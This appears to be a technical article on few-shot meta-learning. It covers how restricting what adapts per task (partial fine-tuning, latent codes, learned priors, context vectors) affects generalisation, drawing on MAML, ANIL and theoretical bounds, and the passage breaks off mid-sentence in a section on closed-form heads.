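# Limiting what is learned per task in few-shot learning: partial fine-tuning, latent spaces, learned priors and context vectors

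## What is the per-task learner, and what does it mean to limit it?

Few-shot learning is machine learning from only a handful of labelled examples per task, such as one photograph each of five unfamiliar animals or ten measurements of an unknown curve. A neural network trained from scratch on so few examples will usually overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of those examples and fails on new ones. Few-shot methods therefore use knowledge from earlier, related tasks. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", a system trains on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Its designer has to decide what stays the same across tasks and what may change for each new one. Letting little change is one way to keep the system from overfitting.

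An "N-way K-shot" task is a few-shot classification task with N classes and K labelled examples of each. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to build such tasks. Researchers divide the classes of a large labelled dataset into two non-overlapping groups, one for training and one for testing. They make each task by drawing N classes from one group and K examples of each class. These N × K examples are the support set, from which the network learns the task. A 5-way 1-shot task has a support set of five images. Further examples of the same N classes form the query set, which is used to measure how well the network learned. Many papers call the two sets the task's training and test data, but Ren and colleagues chose "support" and "query" to avoid confusion with the training and test tasks.

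Learning then happens at two levels. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write it as one optimisation inside another. With $S_i$ and $Q_i$ for the support and query sets of task $i$:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega), \omega, Q_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta, \omega, S_i)$$

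The right-hand problem is the inner loop, which fits the parameters $\theta_i$ to one support set. The left-hand problem is the outer loop, which adjusts the shared parameters $\omega$ so that the inner loop performs well on query sets. The per-task learner consists of $\theta_i$ and the rule that changes them. The outer loop stops when meta-training ends. In the formal account in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), $\omega$ stays fixed throughout testing, and each test task gets its own brief round of inner learning before its score counts.

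### MAML and one sine wave

The reference point for most of this work is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Its shared knowledge is nothing more than a set of starting weights $\theta$ for an ordinary network $f$. The inner loop takes one or a few steps of gradient descent from there:

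$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{S_i}(f_\theta)$$

The outer loop then moves the starting weights so that the networks it gets *after* those steps do better on the query sets:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{Q_i}(f_{\theta_i'})$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two step sizes. The second equation measures the loss at $\theta_i'$ but takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$, so the calculation has to pass back through the inner step. By the chain rule, each task contributes

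$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}_{S_i}(f_\theta)\big)\, \nabla_{\theta_i'} \mathcal{L}_{Q_i}(f_{\theta_i'})$$

and the second derivatives in the bracket make MAML expensive. They turn out to matter little. When Finn and colleagues dropped them, accuracy on one standard image test went from 48.7% to 48.1%, well within the margin of error, and network computation ran about a third faster.

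Their simplest experiment is small enough to follow by hand. Each task is a sine wave, $y = A\sin(x - \varphi)$, with an amplitude $A$ between 0.1 and 5 and a phase $\varphi$ between 0 and π. The network estimates $y$ from $x$ using two hidden layers of 40 units each, and has 1,761 adjustable numbers, including biases. Suppose the task drawn has $A = 2$ and $\varphi = 1$.

1. Draw ten values of $x$ between −5 and 5 and compute $y$ for each. At $x = 2.57$, for instance, $y$ is 2.0. These ten pairs are the support set.
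2. Run the starting network on the ten inputs and take the mean squared error of its outputs.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to all 1,761 numbers, and subtract 0.01 times the gradient. The result, $\theta'$, is a network for this wave only.
4. Draw fresh points from the same wave, the query set, and measure the error of $\theta'$ on them.
5. During meta-training, add up the query errors over a batch of waves and adjust $\theta$ to lower the total. On a test task this step falls away: $\theta'$ is the answer, and the next wave starts from the same $\theta$ again.

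A network that ignored the support set could do no better than predict the average of all the sine waves, which has a mean squared error of about 3.0 for these ranges of amplitude and phase. With five support points, MAML's error was 0.67 after one inner step and 0.35 after ten. For comparison, Finn and colleagues pretrained a network on all the waves at once and fine-tuned it on the same five points. Its error was 2.41 after one step and 2.19 after ten, not much better than the average curve. The MAML network also recovered the other half of the wave when all the support points lay in one half of the input range. So the starting weights already encode the general shape of a sine, and the inner loop mainly has to find the amplitude and phase.

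### Two ways to overfit

The pretrained network in that comparison shows learner overfitting because it adapts to the support set in a way that fails on the query set. Five points only weakly constrain its 1,761 parameters, and gradient descent from a poor starting point bends the curve towards those points without recovering the wave between and beyond them. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) defines the term across tasks, for a learner that uses the support sets of its training tasks well but cannot do the same on new tasks. Learner overfitting covers both failures, since in both the system uses the support set badly rather than ignoring it.

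Memorisation overfitting is close to the reverse. The system solves its training tasks from the shared parameters alone and ignores the support set. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, illustrate it with photographs of objects at various angles. Each object is a task, and the network must output the object's rotation from a "zero" position that someone fixed arbitrarily for that object. With 50 training objects, a network can simply learn all 50 zero positions by heart, recognise the object in the query image and read off the angle. A new object defeats it, because the zero position of that object appears only in the support set, which the network never learned to use. Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when

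$$I(\hat{y}^*; D \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

that is, when the support set $D$ carries no information about the prediction $\hat{y}^*$ beyond what the query input $x^*$ and the shared parameters $\theta$ already determine.

Image classification can easily avoid this problem by shuffling labels between tasks, as standard benchmarks do. If one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another reverses the labels, no fixed network can solve both, so the learner needs the support set. When Rajendran and colleagues removed the shuffling from one benchmark, MAML reached 30.2% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks, compared with 46.0% under the usual procedure and 20% for guessing. The unshuffled tasks also used fixed groups of classes. Shuffling labels within those groups raised accuracy to 42.7%, so most of the loss came from the fixed labels and little from the reduced variety of tasks.

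The runs without shuffling also show how to distinguish the two failures. In one run, accuracy on the training tasks was already high before any inner-loop updates, which indicates memorisation. In another, accuracy rose only after the inner loop, so the network was using the support set, yet it still did poorly on validation tasks. The two runs differed only in their random seed. The term "meta-overfitting" has no settled meaning in this literature. Hospedales and colleagues use it for shared knowledge that fits the training tasks too tightly. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the way MAML updates an entire network on a few data points, which is much closer to learner overfitting.

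### Capacity, and four ways to limit it

The capacity of a per-task learner is the range of different functions it can reach from its starting point. The number of parameters is a rough guide to this and sometimes a poor one. MAML's sine network has 1,761 parameters, but with an inner step size of zero it can reach only one function, whatever the support set. With $M$ steps of size $\alpha$, and gradients no longer than $G$, the parameters end up at most $\alpha M G$ from where they began. A single step is restricted further. The gradient of a squared error over ten points is a weighted sum of ten vectors, one for each input, and the $y$ values affect only the coefficients, so for any given ten inputs, one step can move the parameters in at most ten independent directions.

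Step size and number of steps therefore limit the learner just as freezing weights does, and they complicate comparisons. On images, Finn and colleagues trained MAML with five inner steps and tested it with ten. Zintgraf and colleagues used two steps for both and compared their results with the published MAML scores, so the two methods differ in more than the number of parameters they adapt. More steps don't always hurt. On the sine waves, MAML's error kept falling through ten steps, although it was trained with one.

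Apart from the step settings, researchers have limited the per-task learner in four main ways.

| Way of limiting | What the inner loop changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fine-tuning | Some of the existing weights, for example the last layer | The other weights |
| Latent code | A short vector $z$, from which a decoder $g$ produces the task's weights, $\theta' = g(z)$ | The decoder |
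| Learned prior | Potentially all weights, but with a pull towards values learned from earlier tasks | The prior |
| Context vector | A short vector $\phi$ that enters the network as extra input, $f_\theta(x, \phi)$ | All the weights |

Partial fine-tuning restricts the learner to a flat slice of the space of possible weights, which the designer usually chooses. A latent code restricts it to a surface, possibly a curved one, whose shape the outer loop learns. The best-known version is in *Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization* (Rusu, Rao and colleagues, 2018). A context vector leaves the weights unchanged and selects one function from a family that the outer loop has learned, as in CAVIA (Zintgraf and colleagues).

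A learned prior works differently, because it need not remove a single parameter. In a simple form the inner loop minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{S}(f_{\theta'}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the learned starting point and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Every weight can still move, but a large departure has to pay for itself in a better fit to the support set. The border with MAML is not sharp. Hospedales and colleagues point out that one can read MAML itself as a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which earlier tasks supply the prior for the next one; on that reading, stopping after a few steps does some of the work that $\lambda$ does above.

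"Meta-regularisation" is a natural name for all such constraints, but it has two senses. It can mean a constraint on the per-task learner, as when Rajendran and colleagues list a limit on the updatable parameters among the ways of regularising MAML. Yin and colleagues use the term for a constraint on the *shared* parameters. They penalise the information stored there so that the network has to use the support set, and they say their approach "does the opposite" of methods such as CAVIA that simplify the adaptation to each task. Both approaches can be right because they address different problems. A small per-task learner has less room to fit chance features of a support set, but it does not prevent the network from ignoring the support set. The subject here is the constraint on the per-task learner.

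### Sine waves and miniImageNet

Two test beds recur in the comparisons. One is sine regression, in the form described above. It takes little compute, and its structure is known exactly, since tasks differ only in amplitude and phase. This makes it useful for seeing what a method does, but it is a weak guide to how the method will perform on harder problems.

The other is miniImageNet, a set of 100 classes from the large photo collection ImageNet, with 600 images per class. Researchers mostly report 5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot accuracy on it. The usual split, from a 2017 paper by Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle, has 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes. Rusu and colleagues follow that paper and give the same numbers. Finn and colleagues and Zintgraf and colleagues instead give 64, 12 and 24, which is probably a mistake that passed from one paper to the next.

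In 2017, MAML scored 48.7% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 63.1% on 5-shot tasks, using a network of four convolutional layers. Scores from 2017 to 2020 are now out of date as a measure of what machines can do. *EfficientFSL* (Liao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.4% on 1-shot tasks with a vision transformer, a much larger type of network, pretrained on ImageNet. But miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the pretraining data included the supposedly new classes, and the 97.4% is weaker evidence of learning from one example than it appears. Scores for small networks have changed little. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 52.8% on 1-shot tasks and 69.5% on 5-shot tasks for a compact encoder trained on miniImageNet tasks.

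Network size also strongly influenced scores in the earlier period. In *Overview of Deep Meta-Learning*, Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat plot the 1-shot scores of about twenty methods against the network each used, and find a strong relationship. A gap of three or four points between papers may therefore be due entirely to a bigger network. The old scores are still useful where one team kept the network and pretraining fixed and changed only what the inner loop could adapt.

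## Why would a smaller per-task learner generalise better from few examples?

Besides noise, a fitted model can be wrong on new data for two reasons. Approximation error is the error of the best function the learner could have picked, and it is large when the task needs something the learner cannot express. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse function because the examples were few and noisy. Making the per-task learner smaller raises approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but usually lowers estimation error. With only a handful of examples, estimation error tends to be the larger of the two. In linear regression, this trade-off can be calculated exactly.

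### Two dimensions or ten

Suppose a task's output is a weighted sum of $d$ independent standard Gaussian inputs, plus noise of variance $s^2$. The learner fits $m$ of the weights to $n$ examples by least squares and leaves out the other inputs. The omitted inputs contribute variance $b^2$ to the output, which equals the sum of the squares of their weights.

Because the omitted inputs are independent of the fitted ones, they act as extra noise, and the learner is in effect fitting $m$ weights to data with noise variance $s^2 + b^2$. If $X$ is the $n \times m$ table of fitted inputs, the errors in the fitted weights have an expected total square of $s^2 + b^2$ times the trace of $\mathbb{E}[(X^\top X)^{-1}]$. For Gaussian inputs this expected inverse is the identity matrix divided by $n-m-1$, so its trace is $m/(n-m-1)$. A new example brings its own noise and its own omitted part on top, and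 the expected squared test error comes to

$$(s^2 + b^2)\left(1 + \frac{m}{n-m-1}\right), \qquad n > m+1.$$

Approximation error enters through $b^2$ and estimation error through the fraction. With $d = 10$ and $s^2 = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| Examples, $n$ | Error, fitting all 10 | Error, fitting the right 2 ($b^2 = 0$) | Value of $b^2$ at which the two learners tie |
|---|---|---|---|
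| 12 | 11.00 | 1.22 | 8.00 |
| 20 | 2.11 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

At 20 examples the small learner's error is $1.12(1 + b^2)$, so it wins as long as the eight inputs it ignores contribute less than 0.89 to the variance of the output, nearly as much as the noise does. At 200 examples they may contribute only 0.04. In general the small learner wins when

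$$\frac{b^2}{d-m} < \frac{s^2}{n-d-1},$$

that is, when the average square of an omitted weight is below the noise variance divided by $n-d-1$. No size is right for every amount of data. A restriction that helps with 20 examples can be a plain handicap with 200.

The example also depends on fitting the *right* two dimensions. Suppose the task's signal has variance 4, all of it in two inputs, and the learner fits two others. Then $b^2 = 4$ and the expected error at 20 examples is 5.59, compared with 2.11 for fitting all ten inputs and 5 for always predicting zero. Fitting fewer inputs doesn't help by itself here. Twenty examples of the new task are a poor basis for choosing two inputs out of ten, so the knowledge of which two to fit has to come from somewhere else.

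### Paying for the right dimensions with other tasks

In meta-learning it comes from earlier tasks, and Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out what that costs. Ordinary learning theory takes as given a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, the set of functions from which a learner may choose. Baxter's learner instead receives a whole family of such spaces and has to choose one. It does so by sampling tasks from an "environment", which is a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks, and it looks for a space with a low value of

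$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the expected error of function $h$ on task $P$. The quantity is the error of the best function in the space for each task, averaged over tasks. It therefore measures how well the space suits the environment but excludes estimation error, which depends on the size of the space. For this reason, the family must contain only restricted spaces, since a space of all possible functions would fit every task without reducing the number of examples each task needs.

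Baxter applied this to a neural network with $W$ shared weights that compute $k$ features, and a separate output layer of $k+1$ weights for each task. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

$$k + \frac{W}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of training tasks. A new task then needs a number proportional to $k$, because only its output layer remains to be learned. With $W = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, a task learned alone needs about 10,010 units of data and each of 10,000 tasks learned together needs 11. The shared weights haven't become free. The training tasks have split the bill.

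These upper bounds are too loose to use for planning experiments. For the features to carry over to new tasks, the theorem requires $T$ to grow in proportion to $W$. Its general form has a constant of $256/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of tasks, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires more than 50,000 tasks, however simple the family. The theorem is still useful for showing how the requirement divides between training tasks and the new task, and as a reminder that most of what a meta-learner fits is shared. *Learning an Explicit Hyper-parameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks* (Shu, Meng and Xu, 2023) also derives bounds that separate the complexity of the task learner from that of the meta-learner, and it regularises the meta-learner.

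### Bounds for a shared linear subspace

Sharper results exist for linear features. Suppose every task's weight vector lies in one $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, so that task $t$ has outputs

$$y = w_t^\top B^\top x + \text{noise},$$

where the $d \times k$ matrix $B$ holds the shared directions and $w_t$ holds the $k$ numbers peculiar to the task. Specifying the subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers. With $d = 10$ and $k = 2$, that makes 16 shared numbers and 2 per task, where separate regressions would fit 10 per task. Over a hundred tasks the total drops from 1,000 to 216, and the new task's own examples have to settle only 2.

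Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, turned this count into a guarantee. Their learner fits $B$ and all the $w_t$ together on $T$ training tasks with $n_1$ examples each, then freezes $B$ and fits a new $w$ to $n$ examples of the new task. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected error in excess of the best possible predictor is at most a constant times

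$$\frac{s^2}{c}\cdot\frac{dk}{n_1T}\,\ln(\kappa n_1) \;+\; \frac{s^2}{n}\Big(k + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

The term with $n_1T$ underneath is the cost of learning the subspace, and every example of every training task helps to reduce it. The term with $n$ underneath is the cost of learning the new task, and it depends on $k$ where ordinary regression would have $d$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 50$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the new-task term is 0.2, and 50,000 training examples in all would bring the subspace term down to the same level. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

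- The inputs have no heavy tails, and the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. The constant $c$ measures how fully they do so, and $\kappa$ how uneven the variation is. A shift to a new domain can break this condition.
- The training tasks use all $k$ directions to a similar degree.
- The new task comes from a distribution that favours no direction strongly. Without this, the bound grows by a factor of at most $k$.
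- There are at least $2k$ training tasks, each with many more than $d$ examples, and the new task has more than about $k$.

The requirement of more than $d$ examples per training task does not match few-shot practice. With that many examples, each training task could be learned on its own, but the training tasks in a benchmark such as miniImageNet are as small as the test tasks. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) removes the requirement but assumes Gaussian inputs. Its estimator averages the matrices $y^2 x x^\top$ over all training examples and keeps the top $k$ eigenvectors. Outputs tend to be large when the input points along a direction that the tasks use, so weighting by $y^2$ gives those directions more weight in the average. This works with a constant number of examples per task, too few to learn any single task, provided the number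 of tasks is of order $dk$.

This estimator relies heavily on Gaussian inputs. *Sample Efficient Subspace-based Representations for Nonlinear Meta-Learning* (2021) shows that such inputs allow it to find the subspace even when the tasks are nonlinear. But photographs are not Gaussian, and nobody trains image classifiers with this estimator. *Few-shot Multi-Task Learning of Linear Invariant Features with Meta Subspace Pursuit* (2024) reports a result from Collins and colleagues that is closer to practice. In the linear setting, MAML can also learn the shared subspace, as can a variant with almost no inner loop.

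Tripuraneni and colleagues also show how an imperfect subspace affects the new task. If $\theta$ is the largest angle between the learned subspace and the true one, the squared error in the new task's weights is of the order of

$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{k}{n}.$$

The angle has the same role as $b^2$ in the regression example. For a task with signal variance 4, a two-dimensional subspace tilted by $\theta$ misses at most $4\sin^2\theta$ of that variance. By the break-even values in the table, the small learner is sure to do better if the tilt is below about 28° with 20 examples, or below about 6° with 200. So the more data the new task has, the better the shared features must be to justify using them. When $\sin^2\theta$ is much larger than $d/n$, transfer can do more harm than good. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate that, for well-spread tasks, transfer helps when the ratio of training examples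 to new-task examples is much larger than $k^2$.

Better shared features do not reduce the $k/n$ term. Unlimited training tasks would give the exact subspace, but the learner would still have to estimate $k$ numbers from $n$ noisy examples. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar term in its bound for agents that adapt to new environments. The term measures how much information each adapted policy retains about its own environment, and it stays above zero even with infinitely many training environments.

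### Two meanings of task diversity

All of the above requires sufficiently varied training tasks. Suppose the shared subspace has two directions but every training task uses only one of them. The training data then contain no information about the other, so no algorithm can recover it. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that the error of *any* estimator of the subspace grows as the least-used direction becomes rarer. More examples per task do not fix this, which is why it is not enough to assume that tasks are drawn at random from a common distribution. In 2016, Andreas Maurer and colleagues gave an example where, under that assumption alone, the error cannot fall faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ however many examples each task has. Du and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the training tasks cover all the directions.

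Diversity can also mean that tasks depart from the shared structure, and then it hurts. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, let each task's weights have variance 1 along each of $k$ shared directions and variance $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, along each of the others. They call $\varphi$ the task diversity. The share of the variance that lies inside the common subspace is

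$$\frac{k}{k + \varphi(d-k)},$$

and they find, in theory and in simulation, that accuracy on new tasks depends on this share as well as on how precisely the learner has located the subspace.

Their model fits the regression example, where the average $b^2$ is $\varphi(d-k)$. With ten inputs, two shared directions and $\varphi = 0.1$, about 71% of the variance is shared and $b^2$ averages 0.8. At 20 examples the two-dimensional learner is slightly ahead of the ten-dimensional one, with an error of 2.01 against 2.11. At 200 examples it is well behind, with 1.82 against 1.05. Datta and colleagues' own learner keeps all $d$ weights and pulls the unshared part towards zero, a form of learned prior, so it does not require a choice between the two.

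Advice to train on more diverse tasks should therefore specify which directions those tasks need to cover, because in theory covering directions that a new task does not use does not help it. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares uniform sampling of training tasks with a scheme that gives equal weight to each branch of a tree of similar tasks. In its time-series experiments, results tracked the sampled tasks' similarity to the test tasks more closely than their diversity. This is a correlation across two sampling schemes, but it agrees with the theory.

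Task variety also affects memorisation. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. One experiment keeps the total at 1.2 million training prompts and raises the number of distinct tasks from 24 to 192, which cuts the prompts per task from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap between performance on training tasks and on unseen tasks narrows, partly because accuracy on the training tasks falls if the learner's features are fixed, but mostly because performance on unseen tasks improves if the learner can adapt its features.

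### Why a parameter count proves little

Networks with far more weights than training examples often generalise well, as networks trained with MAML do on sine waves. Estimation error therefore does not simply grow with the number of parameters.

The regression formula stops at $m = n-2$. Beyond $m = n$ many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the result depends on which one the learner picks. Gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. If all $d$ inputs are in use and $d > n+1$, its expected test error is

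$$s^2 + \lVert\beta\rVert^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right) + \frac{s^2 n}{d-n-1},$$

where $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is the variance of the signal. With 20 examples and $s^2 = 1$, the last term, which is the part due to noise, is 20 for $d = 22$ and only 0.11 for $d = 200$. Here the learner with nine times as many parameters is far less sensitive to noise. It also learns very little, since it misses 90% of the signal. Gradient descent can move the weights only along combinations of the 20 inputs it has seen, and 20 directions chosen blindly out of 200 catch a tenth of the signal on average. By parameter count this learner is large, and by what it can do with 20 examples it is small and badly aimed.

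Shared parameters can improve the aim without removing anything. Du and colleagues give a simple version in which the outer loop learns a scale $b_i$ for each input. The inner loop then fits weights $w$ to the rescaled inputs $b_i x_i$ under a limit on the size of $w$. In terms of the original inputs, the weights are $v_i = b_i w_i$, and the limit becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{b_i^2} \le r^2.$$

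An input that was useful in earlier tasks has a large $b_i$, so a large weight on it uses little of the allowance. An input that was useless has a small $b_i$, so a large weight on it is nearly impossible. The number of parameters is still $d$. In a footnote, Baxter similarly mentions that a network stopped early does not use its full hypothesis space.

For the general version, with a norm penalty in place of a fixed $k$, Du and colleagues bound the leading part of the excess error by

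$$s\bar{R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n_1T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}{n}}\right)$$

up to logarithms, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\bar{R}$ measures how far the training tasks spread over different directions. For $d$ independent inputs of variance 1, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is $d$ and $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is 1. If the tasks have weight vectors of length 1 that lie in $k$ directions, $\bar{R}$ is at most $\sqrt{k}$. The new-task term is then at most $s\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $s\sqrt{d/n}$ for ridge regression on the new task alone. So $k$ returns as a property of the tasks, although the learner never had a $k$-dimensional bottleneck. In their words, capacity control "does not have to be through explicit low dimensionality". They extend the result to a two-layer network with weight decay, but finding the optimum by a method with a known guarantee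 may take an exponentially wide network.

This weakens one argument for small per-task learners but not another. The learning done for each task still has to be limited in a way that matches what the tasks share, but the limit need not come from removing parameters.

### Restricted adaptation in recent theory

In the bounds so far, more training data lowers the cost of learning the shared part and leaves the rate of learning in $n$ alone. Large pretrained models seem to do better than that, since a new task often needs fewer examples as pretraining grows. Two papers from 2026 explain this by letting the size of the necessary per-task learner shrink. Both build on the same trade as the regression example. Let $J$ be the complexity of the part that adapts, roughly its number of free parameters, and suppose that its squared approximation error falls as $J^{-2a}$. Leaving out logarithms, the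 error is then of the order of

$$J^{-2a} + \frac{J}{n},$$

which is smallest near $J = n^{1/(2a+1)}$ and gives a rate of $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$. For $a = 1$, eight times as many examples justify a per-task learner twice as complex. A larger $a$ means that a simpler learner will do, and it speeds up learning: cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples when $a = 1$ and 18 times as many when $a = 2$.

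Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, apply this to adapters, small trainable modules placed inside a frozen network. They prove that new tasks need fewer examples if a better pretrained model makes a simpler adapter sufficient. To test that condition, they adapted two similar image networks, with 26 and 68 million parameters, to clip-art pictures. The larger network did best with a one-layer adapter, while the smaller network needed a deeper one. Two networks are weak evidence for a claim about scaling, though a second experiment, with image encoders of two sizes attached to a language model, gave a similar result.

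The theorem gives no method for pretraining a model with this property, and training on the pooled tasks may not produce one. Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, show why in a linear model. Each task's weight matrix is a common matrix plus a change of rank $k$, so a low-rank adapter of rank $k$ should be able to supply the change. But ordinary training on all the tasks together yields the common matrix plus the average of the training tasks' changes. The adapter for a new task must then cancel that average as well as add the task's own change. With three training tasks and changes of rank 1, this takes an adapter of rank 4. If the changes are equally large and do not overlap, the error left by a rank-1 adapter shrinks as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of training tasks, so the problem is worst when $T$ is small. Block and colleagues instead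 give each training task its own adapter while training the shared weights. They prove that with three or more tasks, the best solution for the shared weights is the true common matrix, assuming unlimited data for the training tasks.

*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) trains shared features by minimising the size of the per-task learner. MAML judges shared parameters by the error after adaptation, whereas this method estimates how complex a final predictor the current features require in each training domain, and chooses the features that make the highest of these estimates as low as possible. As the training data grow, the rate at which error on a new task falls with more examples approaches the best that any features in the chosen class could give. This improvement is slow. The shortfall in the rate's exponent shrinks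 at best in proportion to $1/\ln m$, where $m$ is the number of examples per training domain, so going from a thousand examples to a million at best halves it. The theorem covers only regression, and finding a concrete class of features that meets its assumptions is still an open problem.

As a simpler stand-in, their experiments penalise the spectral norms of the network's weights, which limit how strongly each layer can amplify its input. They added this penalty to four meta-learning methods, two of them versions of MAML. After training on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, they fine-tuned the networks on varying amounts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The penalty lowered test error for all four methods. This is encouraging for capacity limits in general, but the penalty also constrains the shared weights during meta-training, so the gain cannot all be credited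 to a simpler per-task learner.

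## Which weights of a meta-learned network need to change for a new task?

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested what the inner loop contributes by training a network with ordinary MAML and then stopping some of its layers from adapting, but only at test time. Every comparison starts from the same weights, so any difference in accuracy comes from the per-task learning. They used miniImageNet and the small network from Finn and colleagues. Its four convolutional layers, the "body", turn an image into 800 features, and its last layer, the "head", turns the features into five class scores. The head always has to adapt, because its outputs stand for different classes in each task. It holds 4,005 of the network's roughly 33,000 parameters.

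| Layers frozen at test time | 1-shot accuracy (%) | 5-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| Whole body | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Freezing the body removes seven-eighths of the adaptable parameters and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on 1-shot tasks and 2.1 points on 5-shot tasks. Raghu and colleagues treat both losses as negligible, which is fair for 1-shot tasks, but the 5-shot loss is several times the spread between training runs.

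They also measured how much the inner loop changes each layer's output, mainly using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted combinations of units in two layers that correlate most strongly, and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. They compared each layer before and after adaptation and found scores above 0.9 throughout the body and below 0.5 for the head. This pattern had already appeared a third of the way through training.

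### ANIL: adapting only the head

If the body hardly moves, the inner loop can leave it out altogether. Raghu and colleagues' algorithm ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop) does this in training as well as testing. For a network with layers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$, one inner step gives

$$\theta' = \big(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{L-1},\; \theta_L - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_L} \mathcal{L}_S(f_\theta)\big),$$

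while the outer loop still trains every layer. ANIL ran about 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and four times as fast on test tasks. The table compares the two on images and on reinforcement learning, where a higher return is better. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters, and HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Test | MAML | ANIL | NIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot (%) | 93.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
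| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot (%) | 96.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot (%) | 46.9 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot (%) | 63.1 | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah, direction (return) | 170.4 | 363.2 | – |
| HalfCheetah, velocity (return) | −139.0 | −120.9 | – |
| 2D navigation (return) | −20.3 | −20.1 | – |

NIL (No Inner Loop) trains a network with ANIL, then discards the head at test time. It computes the cosine similarity between the features of a query image and those of each support image, and weights the support labels by these similarities. No weight in the network changes for the new task, and accuracy is as good as ANIL's.

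So adapting the body is unnecessary on these benchmarks, but that doesn't mean it does harm. If MAML's body were overfitting the support set, freezing it should raise accuracy, but on miniImageNet freezing lowered it slightly. ANIL's lead on Omniglot, however, is consistent with some harm. The large gap on HalfCheetah direction is harder to interpret because Raghu and colleagues' MAML returns do not match those Finn and colleagues published, possibly because results vary a lot between runs.

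During training, the outer loop apparently needs a head that adapts to each task in order to learn features that carry over to new tasks. Raghu and colleagues trained the same body in other ways and tested each version with the NIL procedure on 1-shot tasks. Ordinary classification over all the training classes gave 39.7% accuracy. Training on all tasks with no task-specific head gave 26.5%, below the 32.9% of an untrained network with random weights.

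### Heads solved in closed form

The head of a 5-way 1-shot task can reach far fewer functions than its 4,005 parameters suggest. As in linear regression, gradient descent moves each class's weights only along combinations of the inputs, which here are the fixed features of the five support images. Five classes and five images give 25 coefficients, but only 20 are free because each image's five coefficients sum to zero.

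A problem this small does not need gradient descent. Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, replaced the inner loop with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights. In their method, R2D2, a task with support features $X$ (one row per image) and labels $Y$ gets the head

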